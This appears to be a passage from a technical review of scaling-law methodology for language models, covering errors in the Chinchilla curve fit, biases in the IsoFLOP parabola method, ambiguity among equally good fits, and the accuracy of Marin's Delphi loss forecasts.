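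There is also no agreed rule for adjusting the settings. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) notes conflicting findings on whether the best learning rate rises or falls with more data, and *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) describes a dispute over whether it depends on compute or on the combination of parameters and tokens. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) raised the learning rate in proportion to D^0.28. They warn that such choices can shift the apparent best ratio of tokens to parameters, so a comparison between two datasets can partly reflect differences in how the models were trained.

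A toy model suggests why careful tuning might make exponents more stable. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) trained a single layer to copy a fixed teacher. With the Adam optimizer at a fixed learning rate, no single power law described the loss. Once they tuned the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data, D, the loss fell as roughly D^(−1/3) under all seven optimizers they tried. This exponent describes loss, and they did not vary model size, so the result does not directly show how to split a compute budget between model size and data.

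### How often papers leave the settings out

Readers can look for these faults only if authors report what they did. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Forty described their training setup, 36 defined the variables in their equations and 28 described how they fitted the curve. Only 19 released analysis code, and 17 provided checkpoints or the scores behind the fit. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or FLOPs.

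In their survey, Li and colleagues also tested how much one unreported setting, the learning rate, can change the result. They trained models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters at several learning rates, and the best rate was 0.004 for the smallest and 0.001 for the largest. They then fitted loss surfaces as if they had used a single rate throughout, and the recommended model sizes changed greatly with the rate they picked. A rate of 0.001 gave the fit with the lowest error, but 0.004 gave the one closest to Hoffmann's law, so the quality of fit did not show which was right. They also tried Kaplan's formula for loss in terms of parameters and tokens, and it recommended training on a single token however they varied the procedure. They attribute this failure partly to how little Kaplan and colleagues reported about their training and fitting.

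## Errors in fitting the Chinchilla curve, and how much good fits still differ

Hoffmann and colleagues also made mistakes when they fitted curves to the results of their training runs. Their third method, fitting a loss surface, gave an allocation exponent of 0.46, slightly lower than the exponents from the other two. That small difference is the main reason their estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters.

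### Recovering the data from a figure

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the surface using a scatter plot from the 2022 paper. Each dot is a training run. Its position gives the model size and compute, and its color gives the final loss. They read the coordinates and colors from the plot's vector image file. The color scale has only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01.

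They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. Five of these had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues set those five aside and fitted the other 240:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's original fit, with unrounded exponents, was

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

The two surfaces have nearly equal model-size terms, but they divide the rest of the loss differently between the irreducible part and the part that more data can remove. At 10 billion tokens, those two parts add up to 2.275 on both surfaces. At 100 billion tokens the sums are 2.01 for the refit and 2.00 for the original, and at a trillion they are 1.90 and 1.85. Hoffmann's runs used between 5 and 500 billion tokens, so the surfaces nearly coincide over much of the data and separate beyond it. The original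 surface predicts a larger gain from extra data, so the optimal models under it are smaller and trained for longer.

### Rounding and early stopping

One error came from rounding. The Chinchilla paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 10^11 tokens, the rounding multiplies the data term by (10^11)^0.0049, or about 1.13. That adds 0.04 to a loss of about 2.2, while the recovered data are precise to 0.01.

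The other fault was in the optimizer, the program that searches for the best constants. Hoffmann's team measured each run's misfit with a Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. They applied it to the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual loss, and treated errors above 0.001 as large. A run that the surface misses by 1% then contributes only about 0.00001.

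Hoffmann's team fitted the curve with an optimizer that stops when its progress falls below a fixed threshold. They averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. This left the minimum in the same place but made the gradients hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before reaching the minimum. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

Early stopping also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent. They estimated the interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the surface to many random samples of the runs and measuring how much the exponent varies. Each refit stopped close to where it had started, so the exponent hardly varied. The interval does not even contain 0.4565, the exponent that the unrounded constants give.

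Besiroglu and colleagues bootstrapped their own fit 4,000 times and got an exponent of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. Their 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, about 50 times as wide as Hoffmann's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would require 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000.

The two faults have large effects at Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs. Putting each set of constants into the formula for the optimal model size gives:

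| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Chinchilla as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Rounding caused most of the poor fit. Restoring the missing digits closes 87% of the gap between the printed constants and the refit in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a formula fits the data. But early stopping distorted the recommended model size more than rounding did. With the digits restored, the errors no longer look unusual on a plot, but the recommended model is little more than half the size that the refit gives.

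The refit makes the third method agree with the other two. It also raises the exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, but Kaplan's was 0.73, so these mistakes explain very little of the original disagreement.

For budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more, the refit is still consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 FLOPs, the optimal model would have roughly 2 trillion parameters at a ratio of 4 and roughly 650 billion at a ratio of 40.

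The estimate also depends on the five excluded runs. Including them raises β from 0.366 to 0.452. Besiroglu and colleagues still list the allocation exponent as 0.512 with those runs included, but β/(α+β) with their constants comes to 0.57. If 0.57 is right, 2% of the runs can move the exponent about as far as the whole correction did. The loss surface describes runs with so little data poorly, which is a good reason to exclude them, but doing so is still a judgment about where the formula applies.

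### Fitting a parabola to a lopsided curve

Hoffmann's second method needs no such optimizer. It fits a parabola in log N to each IsoFLOP curve and takes the lowest point. Meta and DeepSeek, among others, have used it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that it gives slightly wrong answers even on noise-free data.

An IsoFLOP curve is only roughly a parabola. Unless α equals β, one side is steeper than the other, and the lowest point of the fitted parabola misses the true minimum. The error depends on the two exponents and the range of model sizes tested, but not on the budget, so every estimated optimal size is off by the same factor. This shifts the line on logarithmic axes without changing its slope. With Chinchilla's exponents, the error is about 0.3% when the tested sizes run from half to twice the optimum, and 4% or 5% when they run from a sixteenth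 to sixteen times the optimum.

A more serious problem is that researchers must choose which model sizes to test before they know the optimum. If the tested range is off-center by the same factor at every compute budget, the error is again constant. But if the range is well centered at small budgets and drifts off-center at large ones, the error changes with compute, which tilts the line and makes the exponent wrong too.

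Czech and colleagues applied the parabola method to the IsoFLOP data that Meta published for Llama 3, and reproduced Meta's exponent of 0.537 for tokens. Extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the budget of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method recommended about 60% more tokens than a loss surface fitted to the same runs. Following that recommendation would waste only 6.5% of the compute budget, or about $1.4 million, compared with a perfectly allocated run that reached the same loss.

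The waste is small because the loss changes very little near the optimum. Epoch AI's constants give a similar result for Chinchilla: using 60% more tokens than the optimum, with a correspondingly smaller model, raises the loss by about 0.1% and wastes 7–8% of the compute.

The waste can be larger. On the recovered Chinchilla data, the same comparison gave 37.9%, which fell to 12.5% after Czech and colleagues filtered out problematic data, such as compute budgets whose tested model sizes were badly off-center. All these figures assume the fitted loss surface is correct. Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the surface directly, with a more stable procedure than Hoffmann's. For any given α and β, ordinary least squares can find the other three constants, so the optimizer has to search over only those two.

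### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

A more stable optimizer still returns only one set of constants, and others may fit nearly as well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much this matters on four published datasets of 81 to 149 runs each: the recovered Chinchilla runs, the Llama 3 runs, a set from Apple, and the Delphi set from Marin, an open language-model project.

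They first fitted the standard loss surface to each dataset by Hoffmann's third method, starting the optimizer from 3,125 points and keeping the best result. Then they searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well but gave the highest or lowest possible loss at 300 times the largest training budget, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

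Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a search program that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. It divides the space of constants into boxes, calculates a lower limit on the misfit within each box, and discards any box that cannot contain a better fit than the best found so far. The standard fits had misfits between 2% and 180% above the minimum. On the Llama 3 data, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than a search from 3,125.

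The spread among good fits may be partly due to Hoffmann's mistake. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the misfit over runs and left the optimizer on its default settings, much the same combination that made Hoffmann's fit stop early. Fewer fits would match a better-optimized one, so the spread would be narrower.

Mlodozeniec and Frei could not establish how much of the spread would remain for the real datasets, because proving it for a surface with five constants took more computing than they had. They could do it for a simpler formula with three constants, using artificial data they had designed so that very different curves would fit. Two fits within 1% of the minimum misfit still differed 75-fold in compute at 300 times the training range.

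Two other limitations suggest that the spread understates the total uncertainty. The search for extreme fits could have missed more extreme ones, and the analysis ignores random variation between training runs that differ only in starting weights or data order. Conventional error bars can also be too narrow. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals covered results beyond the fitted range only 61% of the time.

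The factors of 14 and 146 in compute correspond to small differences in loss. On Epoch AI's surface, starting from 10^23 FLOPs, using 14 times as much compute lowers the loss by about 4%, and using 146 times as much lowers it by about 6%. Loss falls so slowly with compute that even a small disagreement about loss implies a large disagreement about the compute needed to reach it.

The choice of training runs can make the ambiguity worse. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data grow together, so their effects can't be separated. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that such runs leave one direction in the space of constants unconstrained, and that IsoFLOP curves, which vary the ratio, test that direction.

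The formula itself is also uncertain. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of Chinchilla's two penalties to an extra fitted power, which links the effects of model size and data as Kaplan's formula did. They test the formula by withholding the eight runs that used the most compute at each tokens-per-parameter ratio and predicting their losses from the remaining runs. For a given α and β, the extra power does not change which split of compute between model size and data minimizes loss, but it can change the best-fitting values of α and β.

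### The Delphi forecast

Extrapolation from one of the four datasets has already been tested in practice at almost exactly this distance. Marin trained the Delphi models to see how far a scaling law could be extended. The team fitted its law to 81 runs with budgets of up to about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOPs, and recorded a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, at 10^23 FLOPs. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, according to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Will Held and the Marin community describe the project in "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit."

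On Epoch AI's surface, a 0.2% error in loss at that scale corresponds to about a 10% error in compute. Marin's forecast was therefore far more accurate than the spread among equally good fits would suggest. The training recipe probably helped. It sets each run's learning rate from its number of training tokens, and warmup takes 10% of every run, which avoids the fixed-length warmup that distorted Kaplan's results.

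Forecasts can also improve once a run is under way. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, used a general-purpose model for tables of numbers to forecast the loss curves of the seven Delphi runs that Marin had kept out of the fit. Giving the model the first 20% of each curve cut its average error on the rest of the curve by 56%.

Marin's next forecast has been less accurate so far. The project is training a much larger model with 535 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active per token. Its official law for this model extrapolates from four smaller runs. By late September 2026, with nearly 15% of the training done, the law's predictions of the loss were off by 0.058 on average over 14 measurements. Li and Liu's August forecast, which used the same four runs and the first 4% of the large one, was off by 0.022. When they left out the measurements from the large run, their error rose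 to 0.079. These losses are from early in training, so the official law may still predict the final loss well.

Delphi's success is weak evidence about the allocation exponent. Marin predicted the loss of a model whose size it had chosen with its own recipe, and the loss is nearly flat around the optimum. If the recipe had used 60% too many tokens, the loss would have been only about 0.1% higher, which is too small to detect with a forecast accurate to 0.2%. Testing the allocation would require training several models of different sizes at 10^23 FLOPs, and Marin trained only one.

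An accurate loss forecast also does not guarantee an accurate forecast of what the model can do. The largest Delphi model answered 25.9% of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard law directly to the accuracy of Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs, and the law's prediction for the largest model was 13 percentage points too low. Including models of up to 10^22 FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points, because most of the smaller models score close to zero, which leaves almost no trend to extrapolate. The team then let a stronger model that could see the solution influence each token the Delphi models chose. With enough of this help, even the small models scored above zero, and a law fitted to results at many levels of help came within 3 points.
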